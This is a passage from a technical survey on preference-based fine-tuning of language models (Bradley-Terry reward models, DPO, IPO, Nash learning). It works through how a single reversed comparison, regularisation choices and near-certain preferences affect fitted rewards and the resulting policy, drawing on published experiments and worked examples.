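Munos and colleagues tried Nash learning on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a preference model of equal size on 92,820 human comparisons. On test data, the preference model agreed with raters about 78% of the time, compared with about 76% for the reward model. They then trained policies for 10,000 steps and had a larger language model, PaLM 2, judge pairs of summaries.

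The best Nash-MD policy beat the RLHF policy 60% of the time. A policy trained against itself beat the RLHF policy 49% of the time, and one trained against the initial model did so 15% of the time, even though it beat the initial model 94% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that this last policy overfitted to its opponent. If so, IPO may have the same problem, because it also optimises against a fixed policy.

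Munos and colleagues state that the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better, partly because the reward model and preference model may differ in quality. They also used different penalties, τ = 0.05 for RLHF and τ = 0.008 for the Nash policies. At τ = 0.008, the limit e^(1/τ) is about 10^54, so bounded preferences barely restrict the policy. The researchers did not retrain on altered comparisons, so the results measure the quality of the summaries rather than how far one comparison can move a policy.

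Calandriello and colleagues ran a similar test with online versions of several methods, using three random seeds. With PaLM 2 as the judge, summaries from online IPO beat those from online DPO 61% of the time, Nash-MD 62%, and RLHF 79%. The RLHF comparison is biased towards IPO, because they chose the RLHF policy after 10,000 steps but let the other methods train for up to 30,000 and selected the versions that did best against that policy. Online IPO and DPO performed about equally well at small τ. As τ increased, IPO's win rate fell much faster than DPO's, which is consistent with IPO's stronger regularisation.

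The comparison with DPO is fairer, but it does not test the problem of unanimous data. In online training, the preference model gives a probability for each new pair, and the DPO loss weights the two outcomes by their probabilities, so a 90% preference leads to a finite reward gap of 2.2.

### Changing the game

Several later proposals still use general preferences but change what the policy should achieve. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* makes the game sequential, so that one player moves first and the other responds. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) makes the players sensitive to risk, which is meant to make learning more robust. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for policies that reflect the groups in a population in proportion to their size.

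Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, object that a Nash policy can collapse to a single response that a majority prefers. The policy still wins at least half the time against any rival, but it does not reflect the minority's preferences. Showing users several samples does not help the minority, because the samples are nearly all the same.

In one proposed game with k + 1 players, a player wins if a user prefers its response to all the others. When all players use the same equilibrium policy, each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time, and none can do better by switching policies. So if a user sees k samples from that policy and one response from any rival, the user's favourite will be one of the k samples at least k/(k + 1) of the time. This guarantees a rate of at least 67% for two samples and 90% for nine. Cai and Zheng prove that no method can guarantee a higher rate in general.

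## The case that regularised reward training is stable enough

In practice, people don't train a reward model until its rewards reach infinity. Azar and colleagues observe that a separately trained reward model ends up underfitted, which lets the KL penalty keep the policy near the reference. DPO loses this protection, so they aim their criticism mainly at DPO. Stopping DPO's training early can restore some of the protection. Azar and colleagues cite earlier experience with regularised reward models but don't measure the effect.

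### One judgement per pair

Most preference datasets contain a single judgement of each pair of responses, so the observed win rate for each pair is always 0 or 1. Using more raters does not necessarily change this. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators judged nearly every pair on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers averaged the three most similar scores and rounded the result to get one label. They discarded the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement and those whose average rounded to 0, which made up 22% of the samples. Each of the 7,118 remaining pairs has one winner, and many of the pairs that divided the annotators are missing.

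A tabular fit to one comparison per pair would give every pair an infinite reward gap. Real reward models avoid this partly because all responses share the same weights. Suppose a reward model computes reward as a single weight times the response's length. Raters judge one pair of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. The responses in each pair differ in length by one unit, and the longer one wins 600 times. The model must use the same gap for every pair, and the best fit is ln(600/400) ≈ 0.405. Reversing one of those 600 wins changes the gap to ln(599/401) ≈ 0.401.

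Real networks are much more flexible. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion weights on 6,766 comparisons, and a network of that size could probably rank every training pair correctly. If it does, multiplying all the rewards by a constant above 1 lowers the loss, so again no finite rewards minimise it. Sharing weights therefore doesn't keep the rewards finite by itself, and developers also have to stop training early or penalise large rewards.

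### Stopping early

Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit of early stopping by working through one gradient step. If all rewards start equal, the model gives every response an even chance of winning each comparison, so each win raises a response's reward and each loss lowers it by the same amount. After one step on the whole dataset, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses.

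In the 1,000-to-1 dataset, when response 3 wins the lone comparison, this count is about 461 for response 1, −462 for response 2 and 1 for response 3. When response 1 wins it, the counts are 463, −462 and −1. Suppose the step is large enough to put response 1 about one unit of reward above response 2. At τ = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the policy gives response 1 in 99.3% of cases, whichever response won the lone comparison.

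The protection lasts well beyond the first step. Take a tabular model that makes one update per comparison with a learning rate of 0.01. The first pass over the data brings responses 1 and 2 close to their final gap of 1. After that, the lone comparison raises the reward of response 3 by less than 0.01 per pass, and by less and less as its lead grows. Response 3 draws level with response 1 after about 60 passes. It leads by 3 after about 1,500 passes and by 10 after about 1.5 million. Developers usually make one pass. (These figures don't carry over directly to a neural network, where one update can move a reward much further.)

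A drawback of early stopping is that the rewards depend on how often raters saw a response as well as on how well it did. If response 3 had beaten response 1 in all ten of their comparisons, its count after one step would be 10, compared with 452 for response 1. The model would still rank response 1 first, despite strong evidence that response 3 is better.

### Penalising large rewards

A penalty gives the loss a finite minimum, so the rewards stay finite however long training lasts. Let d be the gap r(3) − r(1), and add (λ/2)d² to the loss. The lone win pushes d up with a force of σ(−d), and the penalty pulls it down with a force of λd. The two balance when

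σ(−d) = λd,

which gives d ≈ 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and d ≈ 1.6 for λ = 0.1.

With a finite gap, the KL penalty can constrain the policy again. At τ = 10 with equal reference probabilities, the policy gives response 3 about 38% of the time at λ = 0.1, compared with 100% when the gap is infinite. At τ = 0.1, it still gives response 3 almost every time. The gap also has the wrong sign at every value of λ, because at d = 0 the log-likelihood of the win has a slope of 1/2 and the λ penalty has a slope of zero.

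Penalising each reward separately can work better. Suppose the developer adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss. Response 1 can keep a positive reward because it has 462 more wins than losses against response 2, while response 3 has only one win to support a positive reward. At λ = 0.1, response 3's reward is still about 1.7 higher than response 1's, but once λ exceeds about 1.5, response 1 has the highest reward.

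Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker constraint in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They penalise the square of the average reward in each training batch, which pulls the average towards zero. A batch with rewards of 10 and −10 therefore incurs no penalty. In a tabular model the method would leave every gap between rewards unchanged, since subtracting a constant from all the rewards can bring the average to zero. The paper also gives a gradient proportional to each response's own reward, but that is the gradient of a penalty on each squared reward, not on the squared average.

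The penalty may still help in a neural network, where shifting the average also shifts the shared weights. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary training spreads out the magnitudes of the network's internal representations, and that their penalty reduces the spread. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. The penalised models agreed with these scores better than the ordinary ones did, including on new prompts and on responses from language models absent from the training data. When they trained a small policy against each kind of reward model, the true reward levelled off in the second half of training with the ordinary model but kept rising with the penalised one.

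Hong and colleagues also trained models with 8 billion weights on a public dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs with known winners. As λ rose from 0 to 0.01, accuracy on pairs with subtle differences rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The case for the penalty therefore depends on subtle pairs mattering more than easy ones. They cite an earlier finding that accuracy on subtle pairs is the best predictor of the trained policy's quality. In their own test, the policy trained with the penalty wrote answers that were 39% shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.4% to 9.0%.

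Another way to limit rewards is to train on ratings. Wang and colleagues had ratings from 0 to 4 for the same responses and trained a model to predict them. Its scores usually stayed within that range. On RewardBench, another set of pairs with known winners, it picked the better response about as often as their best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch (93.0% against 92.7%). Keeping rewards in a narrow range did not reduce accuracy there, but it required a second kind of annotation.

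### Pessimistic fitting and data smoothing

Early stopping and penalties act on the whole reward model. The two remedies that Zhu and colleagues study act mainly on rarely compared responses.

Pessimistic fitting takes the maximum-likelihood rewards and subtracts a margin of error from each. To find the margins, the developer builds a matrix of comparison counts. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that include a given response, and every other entry is minus the number of comparisons between two responses. The developer then adjusts the matrix slightly to make it invertible. The margin for each response is the square root of its diagonal entry in the inverse. Responses with few comparisons get large margins, so the policy is less likely to choose them.

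Subtracting a finite margin from the reward doesn't repair the 1,000-to-1 dataset, because an infinite reward stays infinite. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that rewards are bounded and that the best response appears in a fixed share of the comparisons. If raters rarely saw the best response, pessimism makes the policy less likely to find it.

Iterative data smoothing changes the comparison labels instead. Every comparison starts with a label of 1 for the winner. In each pass, the algorithm takes a gradient step of size α on the average loss, then moves each label a fraction β of the way towards the probability the model now predicts. For a pair with many comparisons, the rewards adjust before the labels have moved far. For a rare pair, the label reaches the model's prediction while the rewards have hardly changed, and the comparison then has no further effect.

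Zhu and colleagues' simulation uses step sizes α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. With these values, the rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 in the 1,000-to-1 dataset settle at about 0.40, −0.40 and 0.006 when response 3 wins its only comparison. Response 1 still has the highest reward, and at τ = 0.1 with equal reference probabilities the policy gives it 98% of the time. However, the well-measured gap between responses 1 and 2 shrinks from 1 to 0.8.

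In a tabular model, data smoothing turns out to be a penalty in another form. Suppose the steps are small and all rewards start at 0. Each gap between a label and the model's prediction moves the rewards at a rate of α/n, where n is the number of comparisons, and moves the label at a rate of β. The total change in a reward is therefore α/(βn) times the total change in the labels that affect it. When the labels have settled at the model's predictions, this gives

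r(y) = (α/(βn)) · (observed wins of y − predicted wins of y).

The same equation describes the minimum of the cross-entropy loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards, with λ = βn/α. In the example, λ is about 100, well above the 1.5 needed to put response 1 first. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which all comparisons of a pair share one label. The rewards eventually become equal again in that version, so their guarantee covers only a limited period of training.

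Tests that Zhu and colleagues published in 2024 favoured data smoothing. In their one-seed simulation of the hard case, the loss on new comparisons with smoothing fell until training converged, and the policy reached the best available reward when the KL penalty was weak. Pessimistic fitting overfitted just as maximum likelihood did, and they suspect the unbounded rewards were the cause.

They also trained neural reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on prompts and responses from a public dataset of assistant dialogues. They treated the scores from a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true rewards and used them to generate new labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, so the Bradley-Terry assumption held exactly. The loss on test data started to rise after one or two passes under maximum likelihood, but kept falling under data smoothing.

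Zhu and colleagues then applied early stopping by training policies against the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss. The true reward of the policy trained on the maximum-likelihood model still began to fall within a few thousand steps, while with data smoothing it kept rising. Early stopping alone was not enough in this test, but the policy had only 125 million weights, and much larger models may behave differently.

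### Using a second model to reduce variance

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a preference model on the same comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model and use it to make the Bradley-Terry fit more stable. For each comparison, they take the ordinary loss and subtract the loss that the preference model predicts for that pair. They then add back the average predicted loss over new pairs sampled from the reference policy. If the reference policy also generated the data, the subtracted and added terms cancel on average, so they correct for pairs that appear too often or too rarely by chance without biasing the fit.

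This method helps less with a single reversed judgement than its name suggests. The recorded winner enters only the ordinary loss, so with the preference model held fixed, reversing a comparison changes the gradient by exactly as much as it would under the ordinary loss alone. Ye and colleagues also show that the main reduction in variance disappears when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, as it is for the raters in the 1,000-to-1 dataset. The benefit comes when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong and the fit depends on which responses the developers happened to sample.

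In their main tests, Ye and colleagues compared the method with DPO. GPT-4o-mini preferred the method's responses about 80% of the time on assistant dialogues, but the improvement on summaries was modest. On the dialogues, the cross-entropy loss made the gradients explode, so the team replaced it with a hinge loss, which has zero gradient once the gap is large enough. The change of loss does not explain the improvement, since DPO with a hinge loss did worse than ordinary DPO.

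### Is the KL penalty strong enough?

If the rewards still contain errors, the KL penalty has to limit the damage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak to do so. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), so a response made a million times more probable incurs only twice the penalty of one made a thousand times more probable, each time the policy samples it. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as e^(R/τ). Huang and colleagues add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to the ratio itself. This lowers the limit to roughly 1 + R/τ.

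The difference is greatest for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Suppose a single win has put response 3 ahead of response 1 by 1.6, the gap from the penalised fit at λ = 0.1. The reference policy gives response 3 once in a million times and response 1 otherwise. At τ = 0.1, a policy trained with only the KL penalty gives response 3 about 90% of the time. Trained on the same rewards with both penalties, it gives response 3 about 15 times in a million.

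Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, which replaces one logarithm in the DPO loss. They also cap the reward gaps, since an infinite gap would overwhelm the chi-squared penalty too. In an example they constructed, the shortfall in true reward shrinks as 1/√n with χPO but only as 1/log n with DPO, where n is the number of comparisons, even with the best choice of τ for each. Halving the shortfall left after 1,000 comparisons therefore takes 4,000 comparisons with χPO and a million with DPO.

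They compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds. The table gives the average win rates.

| τ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

Defenders of ordinary regularisation can answer the objection with the first row, which uses the settings Huang and colleagues describe as standard for DPO (τ = 0.05 and one pass). With those settings, the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. DPO fails when developers train for longer or weaken the penalty, as those defenders would expect. The comparison also leaves out the two-stage procedure, where an underfitted reward model would give extra protection.

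However, developers don't always stay near those settings. Wang and colleagues trained their best policy with τ = 0.01. On the RewardBench responses, their model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. That range covers many prompts, so the gaps within a prompt may be much smaller, but at τ = 0.01 even a gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^100 at the exact optimum. With rewards on this scale, the KL penalty can do little to constrain the policy. The policy presumably stays varied because reinforcement learning stops long before it reaches that optimum.

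## How far one comparison can move the rewards and the policy

When the fitted rewards are finite, the effect of one comparison depends mainly on how strongly the other comparisons connect the two responses. If a researcher adds or removes the comparison instead of reversing it, the effect also depends on how surprising the outcome was.

### The effect on a reward gap

For each comparison, let x be a vector with a 1 for the first response, a −1 for the second and a 0 for every other response. Let o be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost, and let p be the fitted probability that it would win. The comparison adds (o − p)x to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the rewards. The residual, o − p, is close to 0 for an expected result and close to 1 or −1 for an upset. At the best fit, the contributions from all the comparisons sum to zero.

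Now add one comparison. Nothing balances its push, so the rewards shift by some vector d until the other comparisons push back equally hard. If the shift is small, it changes each fitted probability by about p(1 − p) times the change in that pair's gap. The total push back is therefore Jd, where J is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the existing comparisons. Setting the two forces equal gives

d ≈ J⁻¹ x (o − p).

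Statisticians call J the information matrix. Only differences between rewards matter, so J has an inverse only if one reward is fixed at 0. J describes a weighted graph in which each response is a point and each compared pair is a link. If raters compared a pair n times, its link has weight n·p(1 − p). Without the factor p(1 − p), J would be the matrix of counts that Zhu and colleagues use for pessimistic fitting.

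One comparison changes the reward gap between the two responses by about R(o − p), where R = xᵀJ⁻¹x. R behaves like the resistance between two points in an electrical circuit. A single link has a resistance of 1 divided by its weight, resistances along a chain add up, and every extra route between the points lowers the resistance between them.

Suppose raters have compared a with c 100 times and b with c 100 times, with each item winning half the time, but have never compared a with b. Each link has a weight of 25, so R is 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08. If a then wins one comparison with b, the gap between them grows by about 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. At τ = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of a over b in the policy by about 1.5. Without the comparisons with c, the same win would have made the gap infinite.

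A pair of responses is weakly linked when one of them nearly always wins. If one response wins 99.9% of the time, a thousand comparisons have a total weight of about 1, the same as four comparisons split evenly.

Removing a comparison has the opposite effect to adding it, so removing an upset can have a much larger effect than removing an expected win. If p = 0.99, the residual is 0.01 for a win and −0.99 for a loss. Reversing a comparison replaces one residual with the other. The two always differ by 1, so the first-order effect of a reversal is R, however surprising the original result was.

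*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* uses this kind of estimate to find influential votes on leaderboards. The formula in its appendix has an extra factor of p(1 − p) that does not follow from the general rule it starts from. That factor would make an upset at p = 0.99 seem less influential than an ordinary result between two equal models.

### Two groups joined by one pair

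Suppose the responses to a prompt fall into two groups. Raters have compared the responses within each group many times, but the only pair they have compared across the groups is a from the first and b from the second. If a wins nine of its ten comparisons with b, the fitted reward gap between them is ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

Reversing one of the nine wins lowers the gap to ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The reward of every response in the first group falls by 0.81 relative to every response in the second, however many comparisons raters made within the groups. At τ = 0.1, the odds of any response in the first group against any response in the second fall by a factor of (9/4)^10, or about 3,300. Reversing the single loss instead makes the gap infinite.

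With 900 wins and 100 losses, the starting gap is the same, but reversing one comparison in either direction moves it by only about 0.011, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.12.

The first-order estimate for the large sample is 1/(1,000 × 0.09) = 0.011, which is almost exact. For the small sample it is 1/(10 × 0.09) = 1.11 in both directions, but the true changes are 0.81 and infinity. For removals, the leaderboard researchers also use a refinement that divides the first-order estimate by 1 minus the comparison's leverage. The leverage is p(1 − p)R, or 1/10 for a link of ten comparisons. This raises the estimate for removing the single loss from 1.0 to 1.11, but the true change is infinite. For weakly connected responses, only refitting the rewards gives a reliable answer.

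Changing the odds of a over b by a factor of 3,300 can have little visible effect on the policy's output. At τ = 0.1 with equal reference probabilities, a is billions of times as likely as b before the reversal and about a million times as likely after it. The change becomes visible when another response has nearly the same reward as a. Suppose the second group also contains c, which beats b six times in seven, so its reward is ln 6 above that of b. Before the reversal, the reward of a exceeds that of c by ln 9 − ln 6 ≈ 0.41, and afterwards it is below that of c by the same amount. If the policy chooses between a and c, the probability of a falls from 98.3% to 1.7%, although no rater has compared the two. In the large sample, it falls only to 98.1%.

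Reversing one comparison can also move a finite fit by any amount. Suppose that many other comparisons hold the reward of a strong response at 5 and that of a weak response at −5. Raters compare a new response twice with each. It loses both comparisons with the strong response and wins both with the weak one, so its fitted reward is 0. If one of the losses becomes a win, the new response has one win and one loss against the strong one, and its reward jumps to about 5. With rewards of 50 and −50, it would jump by about 50. The jump is large because a response well between the two extremes would almost always lose to the strong one and beat the weak one, so the original results provide little information about where between them its reward lies. The first-order estimate is far off here, predicting a change of about 38 when the true change is about 5.

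### Near-certain preferences

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, by Ziwei Xu and Mohan Kankanhalli, analyses this weakness of links in which one response nearly always wins. In an example with three responses i, j and k, the training data compare i with k and k with j, and the model has to infer how often i would beat j.

Let p be the probability that i beats k, and q the probability that k beats j. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reward gaps add, so the odds multiply:

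odds of i over j = [p/(1 − p)] · [q/(1 − q)].

Write s for the inferred probability that i beats j. A small change in p changes the reward gap by that amount divided by p(1 − p), and a small change in the gap changes s by s(1 − s) times as much. The sensitivity of s to p is therefore

s(1 − s)/(p(1 − p)) = q(1 − q)/(1 − p − q + 2pq)².

The denominator p(1 − p) is tiny when p is close to 0 or 1. The sensitivity is then large unless s is also close to 0 or 1, which happens when the two gaps do not cancel. The dangerous case is when i and j both almost always beat k, so the model infers the preference between i and j from the difference between two large gaps.

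Xu and Kankanhalli work out where the sensitivity exceeds a given number M greater than 1. In one region q is below 1/(1 + M) and p lies above

(1 − q − √(q(1 − q)/M))/(1 − 2q).

The other region is the mirror image, with q close to 1 and p close to 0. In the first region, the threshold for p is about 0.988 when M = 20 and q = 0.02.

In the paper's example, p = 0.99 and q = 0.02 in the data. Two training runs learn slightly different values of p, 0.9999 and 0.9801. By the paper's equation, the inferred probability that i beats j is about 0.995 in the first run and 0.50 in the second. The version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, gives 0.96 instead of 0.995 in the example and 0.95 for the same inputs later on. (0.95 would be correct for p = 0.999.) These errors understate the effect but don't undermine the argument.

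The two values of p correspond to reward gaps of 9.2 and 3.9, even though they look close. The example therefore starts from a large difference in reward, and whether one comparison can cause it depends on the sample. Suppose raters compare i with k 100 times and k with j 100 times, and that i wins 99 of the first set and k wins two of the second. The fitted model gives i a 67% chance of beating j. If one of i's wins becomes a loss, that chance falls to 50%. If its only loss becomes a win instead, it rises to 100%. At τ = 0.1 with equal reference probabilities, a policy that chooses between i and j would give i 99.9% of the time with the original data, 50% after the first reversal and 100% after the second. Two hundred comparisons do not prevent this, because each set has a weight of only one or two.

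The sensitive regions are small. If all values of p and q were equally likely, the sensitivity would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 20 in about 0.08%. But real reward models do not spread their probabilities evenly. On 8,552 pairs from a public dataset of assistant dialogues, Xu and Kankanhalli found that Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the preferred response at least a 99% chance of winning in 21% of pairs, compared with 2% for an older and much smaller reward model.

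Replacing the logistic function with a similar curve does not remove the problem. The same paper proves that some preferences have unlimited sensitivity under any model that turns reward gaps into probabilities through a smooth, symmetric curve rising from 0 to 1. These curves flatten at the ends, so a small change in a near-certain probability requires a large change in the gap. According to Xu and Kankanhalli, developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken the strongest preferences.

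They also study rankings of three or more items under the Plackett-Luce model, which picks the best item with probability proportional to e^r, then repeats this with the remaining items. For every M above 1, the region where the probability of one ranking is highly sensitive to that of another is smaller than for pairs, and it shrinks further as the rankings get longer. They conclude that collecting rankings could make preference models more robust, but at a higher cost.

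This comparison gives only limited reassurance about policies, because it concerns the probabilities of whole rankings, while a policy depends on reward gaps. For any two items, the Plackett-Luce model gives the same winning probability as the Bradley-Terry model, so near-certain pairwise preferences combine in the same way. Rankings may still help by connecting more responses with each judgement, but a response that appears in only one ranking and comes first would again have an infinite reward.

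### From a reward gap to a jump in the policy

If a comparison changes the reward gap between two responses by Δ, it changes their odds in the policy by a factor of e^(Δ/τ). Their probabilities change most when the policy was close to an even choice between them. When only those two responses are available, the largest possible change in either one's probability is tanh(Δ/(4τ)), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This maximum occurs when one response goes from leading by Δ/2 to trailing by Δ/2, after allowing for the reference policy.

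The table gives this maximum for a pair that one response wins 90% of the time, after one win becomes a loss.

| Record before | Change in gap | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 0.81 | 20 points | 97 points | 100 points |
| 90 to 10 | 0.11 | 2.7 points | 26 points | 99 points |
| 900 to 100 | 0.011 | 0.3 points | 2.8 points | 27 points |

Reducing τ tenfold roughly cancels the benefit of ten times as many comparisons. At τ = 0.01, a single comparison can still visibly change the policy even when the data contain a thousand comparisons of the connecting pair.

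In *The Policy Cliff*, Xingcheng Xu (2025) studies what happens when the penalty disappears. He treats writing as a sequence of decisions, each of which picks the next token (a word or part of a word). The value of a token is the total discounted reward that follows if every later choice is the best one. Each further step multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1. Values change smoothly with rewards, because if no reward changes by more than δ, no value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ).

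An arbitrarily small change in the rewards can change the optimal policy by a fixed amount. Suppose two tokens have equal value and the policy picks the first. Xingcheng Xu raises the value of the second by a tiny amount ε and derives the rewards that would produce the new values. These differ from the original rewards by at most (1 + γ)ε, where γ is the discount factor, yet the policy now always picks the second token. If the policy had instead divided its probability equally among m tied tokens, raising the value of one would move (m − 1)/m of the total probability to that token.

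If the best response's reward leads every other by more than the comparison changes the gap, a policy trained without a penalty stays exactly the same. The analysis of ties therefore applies most directly where many answers earn identical rewards, as when a program checks whether a solution is correct. Fitted Bradley-Terry rewards seldom tie exactly, but when a prompt has many good answers, some of their rewards will probably be close enough for one comparison to change their order.

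A penalty with any positive weight makes the policy change continuously with the rewards instead of jumping. Xingcheng Xu proves that if the objective includes a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, then changing rewards by at most δ moves at most a fraction δ/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability at each step, where γ is the discount factor. The result also applies to a KL penalty with weight τ, because adding τ ln π_ref(y) to each reward turns the KL problem into the entropy problem. If the whole response counts as a single choice, the limit is δ/(2τ). A change of 0.01 in the rewards can then move at most 5% of the probability at τ = 0.1, and at most 50% at τ = 0.01. At small τ, the policy can therefore change so sharply that its continuity has little practical importance.

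### When a jump makes the policy worse

One comparison can change the policy completely while barely lowering its reward. Suppose the comparison moves every reward gap by at most Δ, and the top response changes from a to b. Then a led b by at most Δ before the change, so an unpenalised policy loses at most Δ by the original rewards. For the groups joined by 900 wins and 100 losses, Δ is 0.011. Even if the original rewards were exactly right, raters would prefer a to b at most 50.3% of the time.

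With only ten comparisons between the groups, the switch from a to c can make the policy's choice noticeably worse. Raters would prefer a to c 60% of the time if the original rewards were right, and c to a 60% of the time if the rewards after the reversal were right.

The policy loses much more true reward when a rare response wrongly comes first. If raters in the 1,000-to-1 dataset instead compare responses 1 and 3 three times, response 3 has about a 16% chance of winning two of the three, even though its true reward is 1 lower. In that case the fitted rewards are finite, and response 3's is higher by ln 2. At τ = 0.1 with equal reference probabilities, the policy gives response 3 99.9% of the time and loses almost the full unit of true reward. Reversing one of response 3's wins changes the gap by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the policy then gives response 1 99.9% of the time.

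As with infinite rewards, such errors become likely when there are many rare responses. If raters compare each of 20 responses like response 3 with response 1 three times, at least one of the 20 wins a majority of its comparisons in about 98% of datasets. One comparison can therefore do serious damage to an unpenalised policy only if it can change a reward gap by a large amount, which requires weak links.

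Xingcheng Xu gives a reason to worry even about jumps that leave the average reward almost unchanged. Users read the text that a policy produces, so a sudden change of style matters to them. Two responses with equal fitted rewards can also differ in something important that the rewards leave out. He cites an experiment in which human evaluators rated a model 9.4 points higher after RLHF, although its measured performance had fallen by 1.8 points. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, a single comparison could switch the policy from the correct answer to the wrong one, with almost no loss of fitted reward but a large loss of accuracy.

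### What shared weights change

The influence formula also works for a reward model with shared weights, at least near a well-defined optimum. The vector x becomes the gradient of the pair's reward gap, which measures how much each weight affects that gap. Two comparisons support each other if their reward gaps depend on the weights in similar ways, even if they involve different prompts. A comparison has a large effect when few others constrain the combination of weights it changes.

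In the earlier example where reward depends only on length, the information is 1,000 × 0.24 = 240, so the formula gives the same shift as before, about 0.004 per unit of length from one reversal. At τ = 0.1, this shift changes the odds on each of the 1,000 prompts by a factor of about 1.04.

The small change grows for responses unlike those in the training data. If two responses differ in length by 100 units, their reward gap changes by 0.42 and the policy's odds between them change by a factor of about 65. Policy optimisation searches for high-reward responses and may well reach such extremes.

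A large network lies between these two cases. It may have enough weights to fit each comparison almost separately. J then has no inverse, and the formula works only with a penalty on the weights. Developers also stop training before the optimum, and the random order of the data can affect the result, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether a real network is also sensitive to strong preferences. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on artificial questions about whether it preferred dogs, cats or birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third from 0% to 100%, in steps of five percentage points, and never compared the first with the third. They trained three models at each setting, with one pass over the data and τ = 0.1, then asked each model to choose between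 the first and third animals 200 times.

The share of answers that favoured the first animal rose from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. When the first animal beat the second only half the time, the share rose roughly in proportion to the changes. This supports the prediction that near-certain preferences increase sensitivity in networks too. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, most of the jump should happen between the 0% and 5% settings, and some of the large changes occurred elsewhere. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that biases in the language model and difficulties in optimisation caused this mismatch. The proportionate response in the second experiment also suggests that training stopped well short of the DPO optimum, where a 60% preference would already produce one answer 98% of the time. Each step changed the results of about 5% of the comparisons of one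 pair, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a single comparison.

Their other test used the Nvidia reward model without retraining it. A user asks for a poison that makes someone ill, and a cautious reply asks why the user wants to know. Adding a sentence of reluctance to that reply lowered its reward by about 3.3. Its chance of beating one harmful answer fell only from 99.9% to 98.2%, but its chance of beating a second, shorter harmful answer fell from 95% to 44%. The same drop in reward had a much larger effect on the second probability because the rewards of those two replies were closer together.

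Xingcheng Xu's team came closer to testing changes in training. They trained a multimodal model with 72 billion weights using separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. Slightly modifying only the safety reward model shifted results on a range of safety and values benchmarks, and so did a minor change to the selection of training data. Both changes probably affected many rewards at once, so the results fit the theory of policy jumps but do not show that a single comparison can cause a jump in a large network.

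## Whether preference-based methods are more stable on the same data

The most direct way to compare Bradley-Terry rewards, IPO and Nash learning is to give them the same data, reverse one comparison and measure how far each policy moves. The two examples below are original calculations, not published results. They use tabular models, the exact optimum of each method, and a reference policy that gives every response equal probability.

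### One comparison against a thousand

Suppose response 1 wins 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with response 2, and response 3 wins its only comparison with response 1. Under IPO, each comparison pulls the log-ratio of winner to loser towards 1/(2τ). Response 1 never beats response 3, so ln(π(3)/π(1)) settles at exactly 1/(2τ) = 0.5/τ. The wins and losses between responses 1 and 2 partly cancel, so ln(π(1)/π(2)) settles at (0.731 − 0.269) × 1/(2τ) = 0.231/τ. The single comparison therefore produces a log-ratio more than twice as large as the thousand comparisons do.

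Nash learning needs a preference probability for every pair of responses. The observed win rates are 0.731 for response 1 over response 2 and 1 for response 3 over response 1. Nobody compared responses 2 and 3, so we assume a probability of 1/2 for that pair. A policy that always gives response 3 then ties with response 2 and always beats response 1. Any policy that sometimes gives response 1 loses to it more than half the time, so an unpenalised Nash policy never gives response 1. The data don't determine how the Nash policy divides its probability between responses 2 and 3, except that response 2 can have at most 68%.

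The table gives the percentage shares of responses 1, 2 and 3 for each outcome of the lone comparison.

| Method | τ | Response 3 wins | Response 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 73 / 27 / 0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.1 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| IPO | 1 | 29 / 23 / 48 | 42 / 33 / 25 |
| IPO | 0.1 | 1 / 0 / 99 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| Nash | 1 | 30 / 31 / 39 | 42 / 31 / 27 |
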